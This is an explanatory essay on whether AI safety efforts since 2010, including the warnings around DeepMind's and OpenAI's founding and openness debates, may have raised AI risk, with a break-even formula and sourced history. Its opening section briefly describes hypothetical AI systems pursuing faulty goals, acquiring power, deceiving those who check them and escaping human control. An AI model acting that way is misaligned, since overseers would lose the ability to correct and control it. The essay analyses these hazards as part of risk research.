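# AI safety efforts that may have raised risk, and whether anyone could have predicted it

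## What it means for a safety effort to raise risk instead

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, a system that far outdoes them. Since about 2010, people worried about such systems have founded AI laboratories, funded others, written for a wide public and developed new training methods, mostly in the hope of making AGI's arrival safer. Critics, many of them from the same circles, now argue that some of these efforts increased the danger, chiefly by speeding up the technology or pushing companies into a race. Others who know the history just as well think the efforts helped or made little difference.

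### The worry, and the people who act on it

Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), define an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They describe several hazards from AI, which they call speculative. One is faulty goals, meaning that a strong system may pursue its developers' stated target in ways they never wanted. A capable system also has a reason to acquire power, because power helps with almost any goal, and smarter systems are better at deceiving the people who check on them. If people lost control of a system stronger than themselves, they might be unable to recover. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, narrows the catastrophe to an irreversible loss of human control and assumes that the danger rises with capability.

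Informed people's estimates of the odds range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Quotes* reproduces the passage in which he gives this range.

The "AI safety community" is a loose name for the people who take the worry seriously enough to work on it. It includes researchers at universities, nonprofits and AI companies, funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and writers on a few internet forums, mainly LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the debate takes place. These roles overlap. Holden Karnofsky, for example, cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, an AI company that his wife cofounded and leads as president. The people who make a decision, those who fund it and those who later judge it often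 know one another well.

### Three things people call a reversal

A safety bet is an action that someone takes mainly to reduce the risk from advanced AI, without knowing whether it will work. When critics say that such a bet backfired, they may be making any of three claims.

Saying that a safety effort raised risk can mean that the forecast was wrong. The evidence at the time already suggested that the effort would do more harm than good, and the people deciding missed or dismissed it. This is a criticism of their judgement ex ante, that is, based on what they could have known when they chose.

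A safety effort can also raise risk because a sound bet came out badly. An action with a 60 percent chance of removing some amount of risk and a 40 percent chance of adding the same amount is worth taking. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky put the chance that a given AI project improves the long-run future at "worse than 51/49", meaning barely above even. Wiblin argued for something like 60/40 over the next few decades, and Karnofsky granted that a narrower aim makes those odds more reasonable. On either figure, a large share of well-chosen bets will raise risk, and calling each of those a blunder because of its result is outcome bias.

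Finally, a person may come to see a past safety effort as harmful because their own values or beliefs have changed, even though nothing new has come to light about its effects. For example, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, pointed out in an interview excerpted in *Quotes* that if only a few companies develop AGI, they can coordinate more easily and are simpler to regulate, but that small groups with great power have a poor historical record. Wiblin added that someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 50 percent may accept the concentration of power to reduce that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent will think the same policy creates more risk than it removes. Anyone who moves from one estimate to the other will also reverse their judgment of the policy.

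To show that a forecast was wrong, a critic needs warnings or evidence from before the decision. A bad result or a change of mind in 2026 is not enough.

### How a safety bet can add danger

Six channels come up again and again:

- Faster progress: the effort brings AGI forward and leaves less time to prepare.
- More competitors: its money, people or publicity help to start another frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability.
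- Fiercer competition: existing rivals hurry, and take less care, because they fear that others will win.
- False reassurance: partial success persuades people that the problem is smaller than it is.
- Political backlash: the effort turns officials, companies or voters against the cause.
- Lost influence: careful people stand aside or lose their standing, and less careful people take their place.

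Even purely technical safety work can speed up deployment. Wei Dai, another writer excerpted in *Quotes*, separates safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can see from those they cannot. Leaders will probably hold a system back while a visible problem remains open, so solving it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the hidden problems. The argument depends on leaders being willing to wait, which is a generous assumption for a company under commercial pressure.

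Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competition between labs that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger their own speed creates. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a rule binding all three labs would lengthen the period to 69 months. Adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given level of effort stays the same. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may ease off, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

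There is also a little behavioural evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. This supports the direction of the effect, but an idealised game cannot show how large it would be in a company with billions at stake. A race also does harm beyond cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if progress doubles in speed, each generation of AI is available for only half as long to help with safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds secrecy and poorer cooperation between the United States and China. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but an essay in TIME said the AI itself may be the winner of this one.

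False reassurance has a mild version and a radical one. In the mild version, which Karnofsky described to 80,000 Hours, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) succeeds well enough that everyone moves on to other things too early. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a motive for doing so: selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept bigger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques may not always lower the risk. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the radical version. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before that happens. Under these assumptions, safety work has negative expected value. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption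 that failure is inevitable, and someone who thinks that good enough safety work could prevent failure altogether has no reason to accept it.

The evidence on backlash is mostly anecdotal. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had heard many stories of people who did good safety work and badly annoyed somebody. He thinks this happens more in AI, where some coalition wants the opposite of whatever a person is trying to do, than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases.

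Lost influence is the awkward item on the list because it counts against caution. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's version of the argument, in which criticism discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, and reckless ones develop advanced AI first. Karnofsky goes further and expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the result would be worse on net. This belief is convenient for him because he has a large financial stake in Anthropic, but that does not make it false. Gan's model partly supports it. When one lab in the model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

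Founding a careful lab to keep influence also adds a competitor, but refusing to found one may leave the field to somebody worse. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which takes restraint seriously as a policy, acknowledges that attempts to restrain development can also do more harm than good.

### A break-even calculation

A small formula makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about:

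net risk reduction = B × k − w × c

B is the number of percentage points by which the safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe, and k is the share of that reduction that would not have happened anyway. The action brings AGI forward by w weeks, and each lost week adds c to the risk.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that B is 0.10 percentage points, k is 0.5 and c is 0.02 percentage points a week. The benefit is then 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 percentage points, and whether the effort raises risk overall depends on w.

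| Weeks brought forward (w) | Risk added (w × c) | Net risk reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | +0.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.16 | −0.11 |

The net effect changes sign at w = B × k ÷ c, which is 2.5 weeks in this example. If k falls to 0.25 because someone else would soon have done most of the safety work, the break-even point falls to 1.25 weeks.

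Both k and w are counterfactual quantities, which compare what happened with what would have happened without the action. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing anyway, is therefore a risky defence. If others would have built it, w is smaller, but k is smaller too if the safety benefit came from the same work. A commenter on LessWrong raised replaceability under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post defending reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The commenter reasoned that the work was neutral if others would have done it regardless, and harmful if not. The reply was that neither conclusion follows, because doing something sooner or differently matters even when others would have followed, and a harmful side effect has to be weighed quantitatively against the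 benefits.

The numbers are hard to find. In the same thread, one participant guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, after admitting to not having thought about it much. With the invented values above, the low end of that range gives a net benefit and the high end a net harm.

The formula counts only lost time as a harm. False reassurance, backlash, lost influence, and an extra competitor that makes the others careless can also do damage without changing when AGI arrives. A fuller version would subtract these harms separately.

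### Whether a lost week does any harm

The formula treats c as positive, but not everyone accepts that. If earlier progress is harmless, c is zero and acceleration cannot make a safety effort raise risk. If earlier progress helps, c is negative and acceleration is itself a benefit.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from AGI above 10 percent should consider it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards it. The post rejects two defences, replaceability (someone else would make the same advance anyway) and overhang (holding back now stores up a sudden jump for later). McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, is less sure. Delay gives people more time to work on alignment, but it also prolongs exposure to other threats to humanity, most of which a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce.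 *Differential technological development* roughly estimates this trade-off using a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. A simple reading of the answers suggests that speeding AI up could easily reduce the total danger of extinction, but other plausible values for a few parameters that are very hard to estimate give the opposite result.

Gan's model shows why c can be positive or negative. State hazard is the danger that builds up each month a system of a given power is in use, and step hazard is the danger that comes with each move to a stronger, unfamiliar system. Safety knowledge reduces both. Going slower gives that knowledge more time to accumulate before each step, but it also lengthens exposure at each level. If there is no step hazard, state hazard is constant, and safety knowledge grows only with the passage of time, then delay only adds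 exposure and c is negative.

Under Gan's main assumptions, delay is very valuable. At the racing pace, one more month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. The AI Futures Project's scenario gives humanity a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so each extra month lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, or nearly half a point a week. That is more than twenty times the invented c, and it would shrink the break-even in the example from two and a half weeks to less than a day. But the figure depends on the scenario's odds and on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured, as Gan says in the companion paper.

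It also applies to a month inside the takeoff period, when the dangerous systems already exist. Time lost ten years earlier could matter much less. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. On that view, the hurry that critics attribute to early safety bets may have done little harm.

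Bostrom's paper is also the clearest example of how values can determine whether a safety effort helps or harms. He counts only the interests of people alive now, whose average remaining life expectancy he puts at 40 years, and supposes that superintelligence could raise it to 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If AI becomes safer over time, the best delay in his model is usually no more than a few years.

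We can apply the same outlook to the invented c. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's count, or 1.2 million a week. A risk of 0.02 percentage points of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths. If superintelligence could end ordinary deaths at once, the deaths during a week's delay would come close to that number. If we also count the generations who would never be born after an extinction, the expected loss from the extinction risk is far larger than the loss from the delay. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that, from this wider point of view, even very long delays can in theory be best.

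In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration, and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper counts only existing people, but Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he would not argue that this is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

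## Warnings about superintelligence and the founding of DeepMind

In August 2010 two founders of DeepMind, a London company set up that year to build AGI, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. Its organisers ran an institute devoted to the dangers of AGI. The founders met the billionaire Peter Thiel through these organisers, and he became their first investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and distrust of Google helped to persuade Elon Musk and Sam Altman to start a rival laboratory, OpenAI, a year later. The philosopher Émile P. Torres concludes from this history, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, that without the people who warned about AGI there would probably be no race to build it.

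### Legg and the Singularity Institute

Shane Legg, the founder who made DeepMind's case at the Summit, had worried about AGI for years. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk, "Machine Super Intelligence", to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The last of his 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*). In 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. TIME traces that forecast back to the start of his career. In the same interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

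Legg's reasons for building AGI at DeepMind despite the risks were partly about safety. He saw "a chicken and egg issue" because people cannot make a system safe before they understand how it will work, so abstract study of the risks would stay shaky until someone understood AGI concretely. In 2009 he had criticised the Singularity Institute, which ran the Summits, for relying entirely on a single, provably correct design. He wanted it to behave more like a venture capital firm, backing several AGI teams and concentrating on safety once one of them made serious progress.

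The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was part of the circle of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who later created LessWrong. The charity evaluator GiveWell described the institute's mission as reducing the risks from AI that far exceeds human abilities (*Singularity Summit*, 2010). Thiel was an early funder, according to the New Statesman (2025). In 2006 he also founded the annual Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and it ran until 2012.

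This circle promoted AGI as well as warning about it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had created a mailing list, SL4, whose stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the hypothetical moment when advanced AI begins to redesign itself. Legg wrote on it too. *What just happened?*, which gives the understanding of someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, says the institute even hoped to build AGI itself. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind completely. Some people close to the institute had never shared its fear. Two months after the 2010 Summit, one of its advisers, Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AGI of his own, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Some of what the Summits spread was enthusiasm for AGI, and any harm it did is a poor example of a warning that backfired.

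### The introduction to Thiel

The fullest history of DeepMind is *The Infinity Machine* (2026) by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. He spoke with Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. According to *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm that takes its account from Mallaby, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

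The institute's notice, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), dates that Summit to 14 and 15 August. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with Hassabis, then 34, speaking there about different approaches to building AGI. Torres adds that Hassabis afterwards followed Thiel back to his mansion, asked him for money and got $1.85 million. Torres is a hostile source and the figure is second-hand, but the outline of the story agrees with Mallaby's.

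Safety does not seem to have been Thiel's reason for investing. He was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few others believed in it, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book. Luke Nosek, his partner at Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, championed the company there when most investors thought AI was a dead end, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Mallaby. Thiel had doubts about the location and compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to another *Book Review* of Mallaby. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

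Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind in 2011, and his link to the warnings is much closer. Torres credits Yudkowsky's blog posts with convincing Tallinn that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. In May 2011, Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute's arguments at length with Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, which published the conversation (GiveWell 2011). Tallinn has since described his policy, roughly, as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. This explains how he could fund both without feeling inconsistent, but the policy reduces overall risk only if the safety work outweighs the AI progress he finances.

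Yudkowsky's role in the first investment is well supported, but he was a go-between. Thiel already knew the institute and had co-founded the Summit, the conference where DeepMind's founders were speaking. They might have reached him without Yudkowsky, though it would have been harder if there had been no Summit.

### *Superintelligence*, Musk and Altman

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how superintelligent AI might arise and why its makers could lose control of it. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and suggested in the same post that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He soon began calling AI the "biggest existential threat". Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog in early 2015 and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued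 existence of humanity". He said elsewhere that year that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He and Musk announced OpenAI before the end of the year.

*Superintelligence* cannot have started Musk's interest, because he already owned a small stake in DeepMind and had tried to buy the whole company early in 2014, months before the book appeared. It may have strengthened his fears or given him better arguments for them. The timing makes the book a more plausible influence on Altman, but he credited Yudkowsky.

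On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable discussion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He joked that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

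Altman knew first-hand why he and his colleagues started OpenAI, but on DeepMind he was repeating what others knew better. He was also teasing Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had publicly blamed him and his peers for endangering everyone. As the head of an AI company, Altman had an interest in saying that the man demanding its closure had brought it into being. Still, other sources support the milder part of his claim. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also gives Yudkowsky a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Torres cites a 2023 New York Times article that credits Yudkowsky's writings with key roles in the creation of both OpenAI and DeepMind.

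Yudkowsky's public stance in the months after the tweet was incompatible with taking pride in any of this. In TIME, he called for governments to shut down the large computing centres that train the strongest AI systems, and to be willing to destroy rogue centres by airstrike.

### How a warning recruits

Anyone arguing that AGI could kill everyone must first show that it would be extraordinarily powerful. A listener who accepts this may decide to stay away from AGI, but an ambitious one may reason that if the technology will decide the future, someone is going to own it, and he would handle it more responsibly than others would. He can sincerely believe that AGI is dangerous, and the more he fears what would happen if a rival controlled it, the more reason he has to hurry.

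Several people in DeepMind's history wanted AGI to be controlled by careful people, but they could not agree on who those people were. Hassabis thought the safest route was a single elite team working in seclusion, something like the Manhattan Project. He invited Musk to a safety board meeting, held at Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk then helped to found a competitor. Musk had earlier bid for DeepMind, "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", as Mallaby sceptically puts it.

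Scientists who love the problem may also keep working on it despite their fears. Mallaby writes that Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he continued his research when he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Bostrom had named part of this problem before he wrote his book. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classified the ways in which spreading true information can cause harm. One is the "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to a potent idea can raise risk even if the idea is already public. Bostrom explained that an adversary must search a vast range of options for the best way to do damage, and that public discussion of the worst dangers narrows the search. For example, if a society talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, its enemies can infer that viruses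 are promising weapons.

Bostrom also applied this idea to his own field. He wrote that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, because anyone who has a good idea will be tempted to share it. Still, "one likes to believe" that such work reduces risk on balance, he wrote. He was working on the typology before the 2010 Summit, since a draft of *Information Hazards* was already circulating (Bostrom, 2009).

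The concept of an attention hazard only partly fits DeepMind. Bostrom's main examples involve enemies who want to cause harm, whereas DeepMind's founders wanted to avoid it. Legg also didn't need anyone to draw his attention to AGI. The concept fits the investors and executives better, since they had many technologies to choose from and heard that one mattered more than all the rest. Bostrom also observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea make it more alluring, so silence carried risks too.

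Legg made a more specific prediction in his 2011 interview, when he was already running one of the companies that would later join an AI arms race. He said that awareness of AI risk was too low, but that raising it could be a "double edged sword", because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start such a race.

LessWrong members were soon discussing how funding could add to the same danger. After the AGI start-up Vicarious raised $15 million, partly from Founders Fund, the post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* described a scenario in which the deal set off a $450 million wave of AGI projects. That would pay for about 1,500 person-years of research with no strong incentive to be safe. The post added that some investors probably saw the potential already, "without much consideration for safety".

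The people involved could see that their work might increase the risk, and several of them wrote this down, but none had a way to measure the increase. Bostrom guessed that discussion did more good than harm. These warnings do not show that the harm already looked larger than the benefit, so they do not prove the forecast wrong.

### Whether DeepMind needed the Summit

Money for AGI was scarce in 2010. DeepMind planned years of basic research with nothing to sell, which, according to the website Neuron Makers, made it close to unfundable by normal venture capital standards. Legg told TIME that he used to raise AGI in conversation to see how people reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers". Others, including Goertzel, had the same goal and their own conferences. But Goertzel could pay for only a small amount of work on his project, and he complained that he lacked the team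 to move fast.

However, DeepMind had at least one early investor from outside the circle. Neuron Makers lists Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, among the first backers. If Horizons would have invested without Thiel, the Summit mattered less than Torres supposes, though a well-known first investor often makes it easier to attract a second.

The shortage also ended quickly. In 2012 Hinton's laboratory in Toronto produced AlexNet, an image-recognition program that showed how well neural networks could work when trained on graphics chips. Thiel's money did not contribute to AlexNet, which set off a rush to hire AI researchers. By the end of that year DeepMind was too mainstream for Thiel. Early in 2014 Google and Musk were both trying to buy it, and Facebook offered more than Google did.

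A company that failed to raise money in 2010 could therefore have tried again two or three years later in a far easier market. Two or three years seems a reasonable guess at how much time the Summit saved DeepMind, assuming the founders would have stayed together. The Summit probably brought AGI closer by less than that, because Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI's engineers did more than DeepMind's to show how capable those models could become.

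An old survey also suggests that Thiel's money made little difference. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, Seth Baum and colleagues asked 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference how much an extra $100 billion would change their forecasts, and the answers moved by only a few years. Thiel's reported investment was less than one fifty-thousandth of that. But the sample was tiny, a typo led some respondents to read "$1 billion", and the median date by which they gave AI an even chance of passing a Turing test, 2040, now looks much too late. The question was also about money, and the Summits' larger effect may have been on who took an interest.

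DeepMind's largest contribution to the race may have been to provoke a competitor. Musk and Altman would have had less reason to found OpenAI if Google had not owned the most prominent AGI laboratory, and OpenAI's ChatGPT made rivals give up their caution about releasing models. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime". If this account is right, an introduction in 2010 had consequences far beyond the two or three years it saved one company. But each step also depended on choices that Yudkowsky and Thiel did not make, which makes it harder to attribute the outcome to that introduction.

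Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* disputes this, arguing that Mallaby's own evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started it for reasons unrelated to competition from China. It also notes that hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons. If the reviewer is right, the personalities of the first people to take AGI seriously mattered a good deal, and so did whatever drew them in.

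### The case for having warned

Defenders of these warnings say their main benefit was the safety field itself. Before them, almost nobody worked on keeping AGI under control, and Legg expected the subject to stay on the fringe until mainstream researchers took AGI seriously. Part of the reason, as Bostrom had explained in *Information Hazards*, was that able academics avoid topics that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. A serious book by an Oxford philosopher, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, made the subject a safer career choice. The blog posts that had led Tallinn to invest in DeepMind also led him to give tens of millions of dollars to the movements that grew up around AI safety. In 2014 he helped found the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on AI risk ever since.

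The existence of an AI safety field doesn't mean its research works. As early as his 2011 conversation with Tallinn, Karnofsky suspected that new tools would make the Singularity Institute's research irrelevant before AGI arrived. If he was right, starting early helped less through the first technical results than through the people it trained and the later work it made possible. Some of those people would have turned to the problem anyway once AI became impressive, as Hinton did when he left Google over ethical concerns in 2023. But without the early warnings, they would have had much less to build on and would probably have started years later.

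Defenders also argue that the warnings improved the character of the laboratories. If AGI was coming regardless, they say, it was better for the leading companies to have founders who had at least thought about extinction than for it to come from a hedge fund or an advertising business with no such concern. DeepMind's sale to Google is a natural test of this argument, because Hassabis negotiated for an oversight committee as well as a price. The committee did not last, and Google has since absorbed the company completely. According to The Wire's review of Mallaby's book, this was one of many attempts to govern AI that he describes, all of which failed. DeepMind's founders were worried enough to negotiate for a safety board, but it had no lasting power over Google.

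## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. The exchange is public because Musk later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines emails from the court documents with others that OpenAI published.

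### The argument for a rival to Google

The founders believed that nobody could stop AGI, that Google should not own it alone, that a new laboratory could catch up with Google, and that a nonprofit that shared its work would be safer than a company that kept its work to itself. Some of these beliefs have held up much better than others.

The claim that nobody could stop AGI got the least scrutiny. Altman's conclusion also depends on the stronger claim that nobody could delay AGI by much and that one more laboratory would not bring it closer. The released emails don't show anyone raising this, although the founders also talked by phone and in person. Altman promised in May to "aggressively support all regulation", but by June he wanted to hold back a planned letter on regulation until the project was under way.

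The founders feared Google largely because of DeepMind, which Hassabis led. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he described its philosophy as one mind ruling the world. Google's later treatment of DeepMind's oversight committee suggests that it was reasonable to worry about Google's control. The founders wanted Google to have strong rivals, and it now has several.

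OpenAI needed far more money to catch up with Google than its nonprofit could raise, and it caught up only after taking on investors. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI (2015) announced $1 billion in commitments. By OpenAI's own account in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), the nonprofit received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that the smallest competitive computing cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger, because engineers had learned to spread one big experiment over hundreds of chips.

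The safety argument for sharing AI was that good people outnumber bad ones. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that if many people had AIs, those AIs would restrain the few that somebody misused. The launch announcement encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents. But the copy that Conn (2015) posted that day in *OpenAI Announced* qualified this with a condition about safety, stating that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The text now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". A blogger quoted the shorter wording within a week of the launch, so if OpenAI changed the text, it may have done so within days.

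### Objections at the time

That blogger was Scott Alexander, whose *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) appeared six days after the announcement. It begins with a parable set in the 1920s, in which some well-meaning people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb because uranium is scarce. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and can be made from car parts, but it destroys half the world if the maker gets a detail wrong. They then post the instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly but causes something much worse.

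Alexander applies this to AI with two imaginary developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any even race. Safety depends on the best researchers joining Dr. Good and giving him enough of a lead to finish testing. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, he loses that lead, and the most careless person able to use them sets the pace for everyone.

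How much this matters depends on whether there is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to far beyond human ability in a very short time, and on whether such a system is difficult to control. Alexander accepts that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because the main problem is then who owns the AIs. In a hard takeoff, people would have almost no time to balance useful AIs against one another, and developers would have to do their testing early, while the system is still weak. Part of Alexander's evidence for a hard takeoff was that humans went from spears to nuclear weapons in a tiny fraction of the time that evolution took to produce spear-makers. But much of that progress came from accumulated culture, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a machine's intelligence would grow.

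Alexander then asked what harm OpenAI was trying to prevent. He pointed out that Microsoft had dominated with Windows and competitors had still overtaken it. He argued that the government would normally notice a company powerful enough to threaten the state and step in, unless the company's AI became overwhelmingly strong before anyone could react. That scenario is a hard takeoff, the case in which publishing the designs is most dangerous. Alexander thought that even rule by Google's founders would be a much smaller disaster than extinction. He suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation by careful people who saw the race speeding up.

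The founders knew of this argument within three weeks of the launch. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that in a hard takeoff, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone would benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

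So the founders had already decided that the openness they advertised would be temporary. They did not hide this completely. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, drafted a reply to Wired saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But Sutskever had privately defended sharing because it helped with hiring, not for the safety reasons OpenAI gave in public.

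Some people defended openness. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander that he expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that a careless amateur who downloaded the plans couldn't run it, although a careless corporation might be able to. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people feared leaving AGI and the choice of its values to a small group.

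In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) distinguished kinds of openness that OpenAI's announcement had treated as one. He thought that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was probably good. But he warned that openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could make competition so close around the time advanced AI arrives that a developer could not take precautions and still win. For example, a developer two years ahead can spend a year on safety and stay in front. If publication cuts its lead to three months, it would lose the race by taking any precaution that requires longer than that. Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and he noted that whether it is good in the long term may depend on whether one counts only the present generation or future ones too.

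*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that however dangerous DeepMind was by itself, a credible competitor made it more dangerous. This further objection applies even to a secretive OpenAI, and it has held up better than Alexander's main argument. OpenAI gave up openness, and AI has so far advanced quickly but without the sudden jump he feared, whereas the competition is obvious. Yudkowsky publicly condemned Altman and his peers in December 2022, when ChatGPT was already out, so this cannot count as a forecast.

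Few people in the safety community raised such objections publicly before ChatGPT. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, admits in *What just happened?* that he strongly downvoted one critical post, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. The founders heard the objections but faced little pressure to answer them.

### What became of the safeguards

Google began to benefit from OpenAI's openness before OpenAI abandoned it. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump, and he listed this among OpenAI's achievements. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote that a laboratory that cannot seriously compete but keeps publishing "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance at once and apply it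 on a larger scale. In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

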